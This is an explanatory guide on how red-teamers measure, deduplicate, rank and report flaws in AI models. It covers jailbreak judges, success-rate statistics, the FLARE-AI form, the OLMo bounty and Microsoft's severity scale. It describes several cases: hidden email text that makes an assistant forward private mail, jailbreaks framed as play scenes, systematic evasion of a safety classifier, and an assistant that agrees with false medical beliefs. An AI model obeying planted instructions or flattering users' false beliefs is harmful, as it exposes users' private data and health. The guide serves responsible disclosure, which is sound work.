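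This is a fair objection to OpenAI's threshold. A minimum of 50 per cent spares analysts from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would be serious at scale. OpenAI sets no minimum rate for other harmful actions by its agents, but that category covers only actions not listed elsewhere, so a hijack that works one time in five probably does not qualify there either. The group could still report it, with enough attempts to show that the rate is real. For example, three successes in 300 attempts give an interval of about 0.3 to 2.9 per cent.

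### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Checking whether Finding A reproduces takes no judgement, because the mail either reaches the second account or does not. Finding B may produce thousands of answers on dozens of subjects, and a person or an automated grader has to decide which of them are harmful.

The cheapest method is keyword matching, in which a program counts an attempt as a success if the answer contains a phrase such as "Sure, here is" or lacks the usual refusal phrases. But a model may write "Sure" and then decline, or give a harmless answer to a harmful question. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared keyword matching with human labels on 400 answers to jailbreak prompts. The program counted a success where people saw a failure in 11.3 per cent of all cases.

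A tester who reads only the first lines of a response can also make the opposite mistake and record a successful jailbreak as a refusal. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks and found that about a fifth began with refusing, defensive or educational language. In one, the model said it could not help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

Many testers use an AI judge, a second model that reads each answer and decides whether the attack worked. A judge's precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are successes, and its recall is the share of the real successes that it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three general chat models acting as judges had precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but recall of only 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst missed 94 per cent of the successes. A classifier trained for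 the task had recall of 0.974 and precision of 0.835, so about one in six of the answers it flagged was not a success. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57 to 100 per cent of cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result exaggerates how badly judges do on ordinary output. However, the sample matches the group's 200 raw hits fairly well, because those are also what remained after a first check.

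Even a decent judge can distort a low success rate. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected measured rate is the true success rate times the judge's recall, plus the true failure rate times the judge's false positive rate. Suppose finding B has a true success rate of 2 per cent on one model, and the judge catches 95 per cent of the successes but also flags 10 per cent of the failures. The expected measured rate is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.7 per cent, and more than four in five of the flagged answers will be false alarms.

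A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between models, because it may interpret one model's style better than another's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, yet it reports failure rates of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other. The group should check its judge separately on each model before telling a company that finding B works best on that company's product.

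### Answers that sound harmful but are wrong

A model can also comply readily with a harmful request but give useless instructions. Chu and colleagues built JADES to catch such answers by grading them in parts. One AI model splits the request into at most five smaller questions and gives each a weight. Other AI steps remove irrelevant sentences from the answer, match the rest to the smaller questions, and score each part from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A weighted total of 0.25 or less is a failure, 0.75 or more is a full success, and anything in between is a partial success.

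In one example, a model was asked how to make a bomb and listed baking ingredients. The answer scored 0 for materials (weight 0.35), 0.25 for its vague assembly steps (weight 0.45) and 0 for detonation (weight 0.20). The weighted total was 0.11, a failure, although a program that checks for keywords would have counted the answer as a success.

Three people labelled each of the 400 test answers as a failure, a partial success or a full success, and the majority label was used. JADES matched that label in 98.5 per cent of cases when partial and full successes counted as one category, while none of the five older methods reached 89 per cent. With all three categories, agreement fell to 86.3 per cent, mostly because JADES rated 48 of the 117 full successes as partial.

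Chu and colleagues regraded some well-known attacks with JADES. The success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 93 to 69 per cent. For the attacks that worked often, at most a quarter of successes were full successes, though the true share is probably higher because JADES grades more strictly than people do. An optional fact-checking step, tested on 200 further answers, raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, to 97 per cent.

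These are good results, but the answers came from models released in 2023 and early 2024, and a judge that does well on one model's answers may do badly on another's. The method also requires a judge that rarely refuses to grade. When Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the grading steps, it refused so often that its verdicts agreed poorly with those of GPT-4o.

The studies also define success differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if its malicious code would not run. JADES judges success by the attacker's goals, so it counts broken code as a failure. Both definitions are reasonable, because compliance shows that a safeguard failed and a correct answer shows that the failure helped someone. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SceneJailEval* that it makes no sense to grade hate speech for truthfulness, and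 they change the criteria with the subject. For finding B, the group could report rates of compliance and working code for hacking tasks, but only the compliance rate for insults.

### Using several judges

Franco had five AI judges from five companies review every answer that a first automated scorer had flagged, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges rated the answer harmful. Between 15.5 and 93.8 per cent of the flagged answers met this threshold, depending on the attack and the model. Over 6,840 answers, the most lenient judge confirmed 66.5 per cent and the strictest 20.0 per cent. The four more lenient judges agreed with one another on 81 to 89 per cent of the answers, but the strictest agreed with them on only 53 to 59 per cent.

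The number of votes required changes both the success rate and the order of the models. The success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.39 per cent if one vote was enough, 5.76 per cent if the rule required four and 1.37 per cent if it required all five. Opus 4.8 was the easiest model to break if one or two votes were enough, but Fable 5.1 was the easiest if the rule required three or more.

The panel saw only the answers that the first scorer had flagged, so it could not recover successes that the scorer had missed. Judges may also make the same errors as one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Franco read small samples but had no large set of human labels to check the panel against.

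The group can get a more trustworthy figure by reading some of the answers itself. Suppose it makes 400 attempts with finding B, and the judge flags 120 of them, a rate of 30 per cent. Two people read a random 100 of the flagged answers and confirm 60. They also read 100 of the 280 unflagged answers and find 5 successes that the judge missed. The best estimate is then 72 real successes among the flagged answers and 14 among the rest, or 86 in 400 (21.5 per cent). Gao recommends publishing a judge's precision and recall on human-labelled cases. With these numbers, a company can decide how far to trust the rate.

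Finding C needs another precaution. The group claims that the assistant accepts false medical beliefs more often when the user sounds confident. If confident language also sways the judge, the judge could create that difference by itself. The group can avoid this by showing the judge the false belief and the assistant's reply, but not the user's original message.

### Asking for the same thing without the attack

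A success rate means little without something to compare it with. For finding A, the comparison is the same mailbox without the hidden text. If the assistant forwards nothing in 50 such attempts, the true forwarding rate without the attack is probably below 7 per cent, and the hidden text is the obvious cause of the 35 successes recorded with it.

For finding B, the group first sends the same model the plain request as many times as it tried the jailbreak. If the model often complies anyway, the jailbreak adds little. The request itself may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published test set listed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's rules, and found only one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed.

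The group then makes the same request of weaker models, without the jailbreak. Suppose finding B makes a leading model write an exploit for a practice program the group deliberately made vulnerable. If a small, freely available model writes an equally good exploit, the jailbreak has defeated a safeguard but given the attacker almost nothing new. If the weaker models fail, the group has evidence of capability gain, which also matters for severity. Someone who does not know which model wrote which exploit should run them all in an isolated environment.

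At least one of the weaker models in this control should have few safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it can do. The tasks also need to be hard enough. Almost any model can write a simple phishing email, so comparing models on that task would make every jailbreak look harmless. Requests about biological or chemical weapons are off limits here too.

For the other findings, the control helps answer different questions. If the email assistant can run on several models and all of them forward the mail, the problem probably lies in the permissions that the assistant gives them. If only one model obeys the hidden text, the problem more likely lies in that model. If an older model endorses false medical beliefs as often as a newer one, finding C is an old problem, but the risk to patients is the same.

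### Filling in the report form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report form to make AI flaws easier to submit, reproduce and triage. According to Longpre and Appel's summary, the form covers the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates, and includes tags that help a company set priorities. Some fields fill in automatically, and others are optional.

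FLARE-AI is a working successor to that form. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release in July. FLARE-AI has up to about 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the ones relevant to their case.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and for finding A the answer is no because the group used its own accounts. The second is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and the answer is yes. The third is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" would stop the form and direct the group to the proper authorities, since even possessing or sending such material can be a crime. With these answers, finding A should count as a vulnerability, not an incident.

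The table uses the fields that Longpre and colleagues describe, filled in with the invented results for finding A. The first six fields are required.

| Field | Entry for finding A |
|---|---|
| **Reporter** | The group's shared email address |
| **System** | The email assistant, web version, with its version number and the name of the underlying model if known |
| **Type of flaw** | Prompt injection |
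| **Description** | Hidden text in an incoming email makes the assistant forward the user's private mail to an outside address without asking. The user only has to request a summary of the inbox. |
| **Impact** | Loss of privacy; outsiders can read confidential data |
| **Time** | Date and time of the first success and of both test days, with time zone |
| **Session identifiers** | One for each attempt, so that the company can find its own logs |
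| **Steps to reproduce** | Set up two test accounts, send the attached email to the first, open a new conversation, request a summary and check the second account. Restore the mailbox before the next attempt. |
| **Statistics** | 35 successes in 50 new attempts (95% interval 56% to 81%): 18 of 25 on the first day and 17 of 25 on the second. Without the hidden text, 0 of 50. |
| **Expected behaviour and policy** | The assistant should treat incoming mail as material to read, never as instructions. A link to the company's own statement on this, if it has one. |
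| **People affected** | Users who let the assistant read and send mail, and the people who write to them |
| **Severity and prevalence** | Provisionally high for an individual user; prevalence as in the statistics |
| **Attacker's means and aim** | Can send the victim an email; needs no password; wants private information |
| **Suspected cause** | The assistant can send mail without confirmation. Whether the model's training contributes is unknown. |
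| **Location** | The country where the group ran the tests |
| **Evidence** | The test email, a screen recording and a log of all 100 attempts, each with a short description |
| **Disclosure** | Not public; no other company told; the group would like to publish after a fix |

The description should open with what happens to the user, since an analyst with a long queue may read no further. It is easy to be vague about prevalence. Longpre and colleagues' sample report, about someone who extracted part of a model's internal numbers, lists it only as "uncommon". A count out of 50 attempts is much more useful to an analyst who has to decide how many times to try to reproduce the flaw.

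The suspected cause is often guesswork. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that outsiders could know whether training data, feedback or a system prompt had triggered a problem, especially in a closed product. The group should offer its best guess and label it as one. The disclosure field matters because companies treat a report more urgently if the flaw is already public or soon will be. Of the twelve reporting systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's had a field for this.

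Zhu and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organizations. If FLARE-AI doesn't deliver to the company concerned, the group can download the completed report and copy its contents into the company's own form. Longpre and Appel would like a central coordination centre to pass reports on.

The statistics field needs more detail for finding B: the success rate for each model and subject, the number of attempts per request, the definition of success, the judge's measured errors and the results of the plain requests. The core of the report on finding C is two rates: the assistant accepted the belief in 60 of 100 conversations with a confident user and in 15 of 100 with an unsure one. The confidence intervals, about 50 to 69 per cent and 9 to 23 per cent, are so far apart that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The company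 can check this only if the group attaches all 200 conversations, including the 125 in which the assistant did not accept the belief.

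## Submitting many findings or a few reproducible ones

A company's analysts have limited time, so each weak report the group sends can delay a strong one. But if the group withholds a finding, the company may never learn of it. The group needs to know how many flaws its 200 raw hits contain before it weighs these risks.

### Counting flaws instead of prompts

Forty of the 200 hits are finding B in different words. If the company repaired the weakness behind them, all forty would stop working, so they are one flaw. In general, two hits are the same flaw if they have the same cause, use the same technique and would probably stop working after the same fix.

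Outsiders seldom know the cause, so starting with the technique is easiest. Suppose the group got the model to write ransomware by presenting the request as a scene in a play, and got a phishing email the same way. The group then sends both requests again without the play. If the model refuses both, the play defeats the safeguard, and the group has found one flaw. If the model refuses to write the ransomware but still writes the phishing email, the play made no difference to the phishing request, and the group has found two flaws.

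Hits that look alike may also belong in separate reports if their likely fixes differ. Two hits may both expose private mail, but if hidden text caused one and a faulty access check caused the other, different programmers will have to repair them. Finding A may even need two reports, one to the maker of the email assistant about adding a confirmation step and one to the model's developer about the model obeying text it should only read.

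The table shows how the pile might shrink.

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Start with the raw hits | 200 hits |
| Remove 50 that never happened again in repeated tests | 150 hits |
| Remove 20 that the automated check had flagged wrongly | 130 hits |
| Remove 30 that only reveal a system prompt | 100 hits |
| Group the rest by cause, technique and likely fix | 20 distinct valid flaws |

Of the last 100 hits, 40 are examples of finding B, 25 of finding C and one of finding A. The other 34 are examples of 17 smaller flaws, two for each.

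Duplicates are easy to miss, even for a company with plenty of staff and computing power. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software and publishes running totals. In November it lowered its count of findings reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program, because many duplicated its other findings and it had withdrawn others. Earlier, when the project was nearly five months old, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only two findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity, 2026).

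Anthropic's "true positive rate" includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers choose not to fix, so 100 reports with a rate of 90 per cent may contain fewer than 90 different problems worth repairing.

### Scoring the findings

Once the group has merged the duplicates, it can rank the findings. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, score each finding from 1 to 10 on four scales:

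- **Severity** is the potential harm in the real world.
- **Breadth** is how well the failure carries over to other contexts.
- **Novelty** is how much it differs from known vulnerabilities.
- **Reproducibility** is how consistently it happens in repeated attempts.

Severity has a weight of 0.4 in the total, and the other scales 0.2 each. The table applies these weights to invented scores for findings A, B and C and two others.

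| Finding | Severity | Breadth | Novelty | Reproducibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B: jailbreak that works on many subjects** | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6.8 |
| **A: hidden text makes an assistant forward mail** | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6.4 |
| **C: agreement with false medical beliefs** | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5.6 |
| **New trick for revealing a system prompt** | 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| **Assistant deletes its user's files once in 200 attempts** | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.6 |

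The bottom two rows are in the wrong order for most purposes. The system prompt trick is harmless, but it works everywhere and every time, and its high scores for this make up for its low severity in the total. The group can avoid the problem by setting aside findings with a severity of 1 or 2 before adding up the scores, and by discussing any rated 9 or 10 separately.

Small disagreements between raters can also change the ranking. If a second person gave finding A a 10 for severity, its total would rise to 7.2, above finding B's. Wei and colleagues say they measure agreement between raters but give no figure, so it is unclear whether two people using these scales would produce similar rankings. Novelty is especially hard for outsiders to score because they can't see what other people have already reported.

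A ranking can also fill the top places with one kind of flaw. Wei and colleagues built an automated system that searched for failures in six categories, such as data leaks and misuse of tools. The full system found 47 vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, across all six categories. When they removed the requirement to cover every category, it still found 44, but in only two categories. The group could avoid a lopsided selection by choosing the best finding of each kind before a second of any kind.

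These counts warrant some caution. At one point the paper calls the model "hypothetical", although OpenAI released it in 2025. It also gives a high severity rating to a case in which the model made up a patient record for "John Doe", because people could mistake the record for a real leak. Another team might have counted far fewer than 47.

### A small model of the reviewer's time

Suppose the group sends all 200 hits as separate reports, in no particular order, and 20 of them describe valid and distinct flaws. An analyst has time to read 40. On average the analyst will find:

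40 × 20/200 = 4 flaws

Now suppose the group sends only the 25 reports it considers best. It sorts imperfectly, so only 15 of these are valid. The analyst reads all 25 and finds 15 flaws, nearly four times as many. But the group left out five valid reports, so the analyst can't find those flaws. If the analyst had time to read all 200 reports, sending everything would reveal all 20 flaws.

The table gives the average number of flaws found for different amounts of reading time. In the last row, the group sends all its reports, with the best 25 first.

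| What the group sends | Analyst reads 10 | Reads 40 | Reads 150 | Reads 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 200, unsorted** | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| **Best 25 only** | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **All 200, best 25 first** | 6 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 20 |

Sending all 200 reports unsorted is better than sending the selection only if the analyst can read more than 150 of them. The group doesn't have to be very good at sorting. If the analyst reads 40 reports, a selection of 25 is better than the unsorted pile as long as it contains at least five valid flaws.

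The last row is never worse than the other two, which suggests that the main problem with sending everything is the lack of order. But in practice, an analyst who opens a folder of 200 reports may not trust the group's ranking, or may put off reading them.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including duplicates. It treats the other 180 reports as worthless, but in the group's pile many of them are further examples of valid flaws. An analyst who read 40 reports at random would find about eight distinct flaws, because findings B and C would almost certainly turn up and each of the 17 smaller flaws appears in two reports. However, an unsorted pile favours the flaws that testers reported most often. About eight of the 40 reports would be finding B and five would be finding C, while finding A, which appears only once in the pile, would have a one in five chance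 of being among them.

The model also leaves out how one batch of reports affects the reception of the next. If only one in ten of the group's reports is valid, the analyst may give its next batch less attention. Some platforms do this automatically. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, filters reports for its commercial clients according to each sender's past success.

Finally, the model gives every flaw equal weight. Suppose instead that one of the 20 would do 100 times as much harm as any of the others, for a combined weight of 119. Reading 40 unsorted reports uncovers a fifth of that weight on average, or about 24. If the group is as likely to select the catastrophic flaw as any other valid flaw, reading its selection uncovers three quarters on average, or about 89. The unsorted reports do better only if the group would overlook the catastrophic flaw more than nine times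 in ten, which could happen if the flaw were so unfamiliar that nobody in the group understood it. The possibility of a rare catastrophic flaw is not in itself a reason to send everything.

### The flood of software reports in 2026

The best evidence that reviewers can run out of time comes from bug bounties for ordinary software. AI tools have made it much easier to find bugs and write reports about them, and several bounty programs changed their rules in 2026 because they could not keep up with the reports.

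Google froze part of its open-source bounty after months of trouble with AI-generated reports. In March, it complained of a "massive surge" in them, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some reports gave invented explanations of how to trigger a bug. Others described real coding mistakes that hardly affected security or were in code that could never run. Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor vulnerabilities.

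This was not enough, and the freeze began on 1 October. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the process of building and distributing software) and plans to give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Other programmes had already made changes. Hale (2026) reported in July, in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, that GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, now has separate public and private bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty, which large technology companies set up to pay for bugs in open-source software, had been on hold since March and had cut its rewards by up to 75 per cent. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, added that several other programmes had closed or had banned AI-written reports.

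Valid reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Willy Tarreau on the Linux security mailing list. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. This rose to about ten a week, with the increase consisting entirely of AI "slop", and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. By then most of the reports were correct, but there were so many that the list needed more maintainers. It was also receiving duplicates every day, though Tarreau said it had never had any before.

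The number of serious bugs has also risen. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities from 21 organizations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

Anthropic's search of open-source software ran into the same limit. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that people assessed 1,752 findings that Anthropic's model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 per cent were valid, and 62.4 per cent deserved a high or critical rating. Some maintainers nevertheless asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for serious bugs.

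Retesting findings and discarding the weak ones helps a company that receives too many invalid reports, but does little for one that receives too many valid reports. Grouping findings by the fix they need is more useful to the second company because it leaves it fewer separate problems to track.

The comparison with software is imperfect. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, whereas a large AI company can hire more analysts. But an analyst can often confirm a software bug by running a demonstration once, while confirming finding A may take 20 or 30 attempts. So 200 reports about a model could take longer to check than 200 about ordinary programs.

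Some companies pay more for better reports. In Google's AI bounty, bonuses for report quality and novelty can raise a $20,000 award to $30,000, according to TechRadar, so the group might earn more by spending another day on finding A than by sending a second, doubtful finding. By March 2026, Chrome's bounty had received more reports than in all of 2025, and Google changed the rules to favour bugs that its own AI tools were not already catching, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*.

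### What a filter can miss

One reason to submit more findings is that the group can't always tell which ones are serious. Suppose an assistant mentions a file called "Q3 layoffs draft", which isn't in the user's folder. The group assumes that the model made it up and discards the finding. Only someone with access to the company's systems, such as an engineer there, could search for the name and might discover that the file belongs to another customer, which would make the finding a serious leak.

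People and models that look for flaws also misjudge severity. Garrity compared the ratings of vulnerabilities that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A group that overrated its findings in this way could hardly rank them, so its choice of the best 25 would be little better than chance.

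Checking also takes time. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Users got those fixes anyway, but the work on the reports was largely wasted. If nobody else finds a flaw, users remain exposed while the report waits for review.

Some recipients prefer to check findings themselves. At the request of maintainers, Anthropic sent 1,129 bugs without assessing them first. Its model rated 175 of them as high or critical. Other maintainers wanted fewer reports, so the best number depends partly on the recipient. The group could ask the company's security contact whether to include the doubtful findings.

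Whether a missed flaw matters also depends on who else is looking for it. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reports in the message *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that independent groups using language models find the same issue while it is still under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy. If this is also true of flaws in AI products, somebody else may report the five that the group left out. But an attacker may find them just as easily, so the group shouldn't hold back a serious finding on the assumption that another tester will report it.

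The strongest argument for submitting more findings is that some flaws are visible only as a pattern. One conversation in which an assistant agrees with a false medical belief looks like an ordinary mistake, and a filter applied to each finding separately would probably discard it. If the group had discarded every such conversation as too minor, it would not have noticed that the assistant agrees more often when the user sounds confident.

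This argument supports keeping and sharing many examples. It doesn't require the group to send each one as a separate report.

### The OLMo bounty

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested how outsiders might report flaws in a language model. It was a two-day bounty held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety classifier, WildGuard. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

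Participants had to show that the model fell short of its model card, a document describing what the model was for and how well it worked. The organizers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. Participants collected prompts and answers, then argued in writing that these revealed a flaw. The system logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. A panel of researchers judged each report on its significance, the evidence for it and whether the behaviour contradicted the card.

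McGregor and colleagues compare each of the panel's decisions to a small peer review. To save time, the panel checked the simplest things first and gave a report a full review only if it passed those checks. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common reason for rejection was that the report gave one example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw.

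During the event, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and a $500 bounty for a systematic failure. The smaller bounty encouraged newcomers, but it also made mass-producing jailbreaks profitable. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for single-prompt jailbreaks. After that, a jailbreak earned a bounty only if it demonstrated a more general failure and qualified for the $500.

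One participant, a security engineer, went through all of these changes. He began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them, but the $50 bounties kept him interested. He was frustrated again when jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to show that he could get past WildGuard systematically. He earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". McGregor and colleagues believe he needed both the early payments and the later, higher standard to persist.

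Another participant, a policy researcher, tested an ordinary use of the model. The card implied that OLMo could give legal advice, and the researcher showed that it did so readily and sometimes made things up. The institute had already ruled out this use in another document, which the participants had not seen. The panel updated the card to exclude legal advice. The researcher had found a real problem without a jailbreak, and a group that ranked findings mainly by how dangerous the outputs looked might have left it out.

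The event also shows why it is useful to group reports by cause. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard had a more permissive setting than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, instead of returning a guaranteed refusal. Many reports reflected this one design choice, directly or indirectly. The participants could not see the setting, so they could not have known that their different jailbreaks had a common cause.

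McGregor and colleagues recommend that companies ask mainly for systematic flaws and offer limited recognition for single examples. They would also like a public list of successful reports, so that people can see what a good one looks like and avoid sending duplicates. They think the most valuable addition to the software would be a way for testers to label each answer by hand, for instance as safe or unsafe. The automated scoring tools caused more confusion than benefit.

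The study is a careful account of one event, but it can't settle how many findings people should send. It had no comparison group and doesn't give the number of accepted reports. Participants could also talk to the panel in person, which few bug bounties allow, and those conversations contributed a lot to the engineer's progress. Still, paying the $50 bounty for single prompts clearly led people to send more of them.

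### One report backed by a dataset

The group can write one report for each flaw and attach all the examples of that flaw as a dataset, instead of submitting one striking example or 200 separate reports. The analyst reads a page or two, and anyone who wants to check the claim or develop a fix can open the dataset.

For finding B, the report would describe the technique and show three or four varied examples alongside the success rates. The dataset would have a row for every attempt, including the failures:

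| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| **Attempt** | A number, the date and time, and the session identifier |
| **System** | The product, the model version and the settings |
| **Technique and subject** | Which wording of finding B the group used, and what it asked for |
| **Prompt and answer** | The full text, or a secure reference if the answer is dangerous |
| **Automated verdict** | Whether the AI judge counted the attempt as a success |
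| **Human label** | Whether a person agreed, or blank if nobody read the answer |
| **Selection** | Whether the group chose this attempt as an example or sampled it at random |

If the group shows its four best examples without saying how it chose them, an analyst may assume that every success is as good as those. The last column prevents this common misunderstanding.

A dataset is particularly useful when many phrasings trigger the same flaw. Google reports in *From finding to fixing* that it has begun sending maintainers a proposed patch with some bug reports, partly because developers lose time on the many false positives from AI scanners. The group can't patch another company's model, but the developer could use the group's forty phrasings to retrain a safety classifier. The group should hold back some phrasings to test the fix, as Transluce does.

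For finding C, the dataset is the 200 conversations. An analyst who doubted that the user's confidence made a difference could read a random 20 with confident users and 20 with unsure ones. Finding A needs less data because the analyst can reproduce it from a single email, but the log of failed attempts would still help if the analyst's first few tries failed.

The group can list its doubtful findings in an index, with one line each. Suppose an analyst has time for 40 full reports, and reading a line of the index takes a twentieth as long as reading a report. After the best 25 reports, the analyst could read a line about each of the other 175 hits and still have time to examine six of them in full. If the analyst recognized two of the five missing flaws, the total would rise from 15 flaws to 17. One of them might be the odd file name that the group thought was invented.

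An index only helps if its lines are specific enough to give an engineer something to search for, such as "assistant named a file that is not in the user's folder, 2 of 30 attempts" rather than "possible privacy issue." The group can use a language model to draft these lines, but a person should compare each one with the original conversation, because a mistake could lead an analyst to treat the group's careful reports as AI-generated junk. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes a working group at the Open Source Security Foundation that is developing guidance to help maintainers spot and handle AI-assisted reports.

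The group may also merge two flaws by mistake, and the developer may then fix one and close the report while the other still works. The dataset makes this easier to discover because the developer can rerun every example after the fix. If 38 of the 40 phrasings of finding B stop working and two still succeed as often as before, those two may belong to a different flaw, and the group should send a second report.

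## Rating severity by the harm to users

One way to rate the severity of a finding is by the harm to the victim, however clever the attack was. A plain sentence hidden in an email gets the same rating as an elaborate code hidden in an email if both make an assistant forward the same private mail. The plain sentence gets a lower rating against an assistant that can read mail but can't send it.

In a post about defending against jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) wrote that "jailbreaks should not have an incident severity of their own" and that severity should depend on the consequences. If a jailbroken chatbot gives one user instructions for a firebomb, Microsoft considers the harm real but limited. It considers the incident more severe if the system then takes automatic actions or if other people can see the result.

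### Microsoft's scale for AI systems

Microsoft also publishes a severity classification for AI systems, with four levels: Low, Moderate, Important and Critical. Its security staff use it as a guideline when they triage reports. For a prompt injection, the level depends on whether the attacker can steal another user's data or act on that user's behalf, and on whether the victim has to do anything first. In the table, "confidential" covers Microsoft's two most sensitive classes of data.

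| What the attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or act for that user, with no action by the victim | Critical |
| Do the same, but only after one or more clicks by the victim | Important |
| Only change what the model writes | "Content-related issue", no level |
| Corrupt the training of a model that affects other users | Critical |
| Corrupt the training of a model that affects only the attacker | Low |
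| Copy a model by questioning it | Critical if the model is confidential, Important if it is for general business use, Low if it is public |
| Reconstruct a training record, or infer a sensitive detail in it | Important if the data is confidential, Moderate if general, Low if public |
| Infer whether a record was in the training data, or a sensitive property of the whole dataset | Moderate if the data is confidential, otherwise Low |
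| Extract another user's input | Important if the input is confidential, otherwise Low |
| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |

Several rows concern inference attacks, in which someone queries a model to work out information it should not reveal. Suppose a hospital trains a model on confidential patient records. An attacker who can tell that a patient's record was in the training data has found a Moderate vulnerability. If the attacker can also work out the patient's diagnosis, the rating rises to Important. Microsoft applies these ratings only when the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the answer, so a method that barely beats guessing should not count.

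System prompts are out of scope even when they are confidential, which is another reason for the group to set aside its 30 hits of that kind.

An attack that needs a click harms fewer people, though each victim suffers the same harm. If an attacker emails 10,000 people and the injection works 70 per cent of the time, about 7,000 lose private mail. If the attack also needs a click, and 3 per cent of people click, the number falls to about 210.

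The scale does not account separately for the success rate, so an attack that works 70 per cent of the time is in the same row as one that works 1 per cent of the time. Microsoft does consider how easy an attack is, which might distinguish the two, but it gives no figures. It rates the likelihood that somebody will exploit a flaw separately, in its Exploitability Index.

Red Hat distinguishes Critical from Important in the same way for the AI models it supplies. But companies that rate by consequences can still disagree about which consequences are worst. Red Hat gives its lowest rating to flaws that let an attacker corrupt a model through further training, while Microsoft rates corrupted training as Critical if the model affects other users.

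### Attacks that only change the output

Microsoft gives no severity level to an attack that only changes what a model writes. It assesses these content issues separately, under its responsible AI principles.

Microsoft's earlier explanation of the scale, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, was somewhat different and focused mainly on who the altered answer would affect. If only the attacker saw it, the problem was out of scope, and the attacker could report it through the product's feedback channel. If other users saw it, or if it influenced decisions about them, the problem deserved a higher severity. For example, a job applicant tricking a chatbot into praising their own CV would have been out of scope, but the same trick would have counted if an employer's screening tool then rejected other applicants.

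The announcement also excluded minor effects. Adding irrelevant information to a prompt did not count as a vulnerability unless it substantially changed the model's behaviour, and neither did finding a wrong answer. For attacks that distort valid inputs, Microsoft wanted a clear change to the input that consistently produced errors and had a demonstrable effect on security.

The current table is stricter than the announcement about altered output. A false summary that an attacker plants in someone else's inbox reaches another user, so the announcement suggests that it should have a severity rating. The table lists it only as a content-related issue.

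### Microsoft's ratings of real attacks

Microsoft has not always kept to the distinction between attacks that need a click and attacks that don't when rating flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft rated one attack, EchoLeak, Critical. That rating matches the scale, because EchoLeak needed no click.

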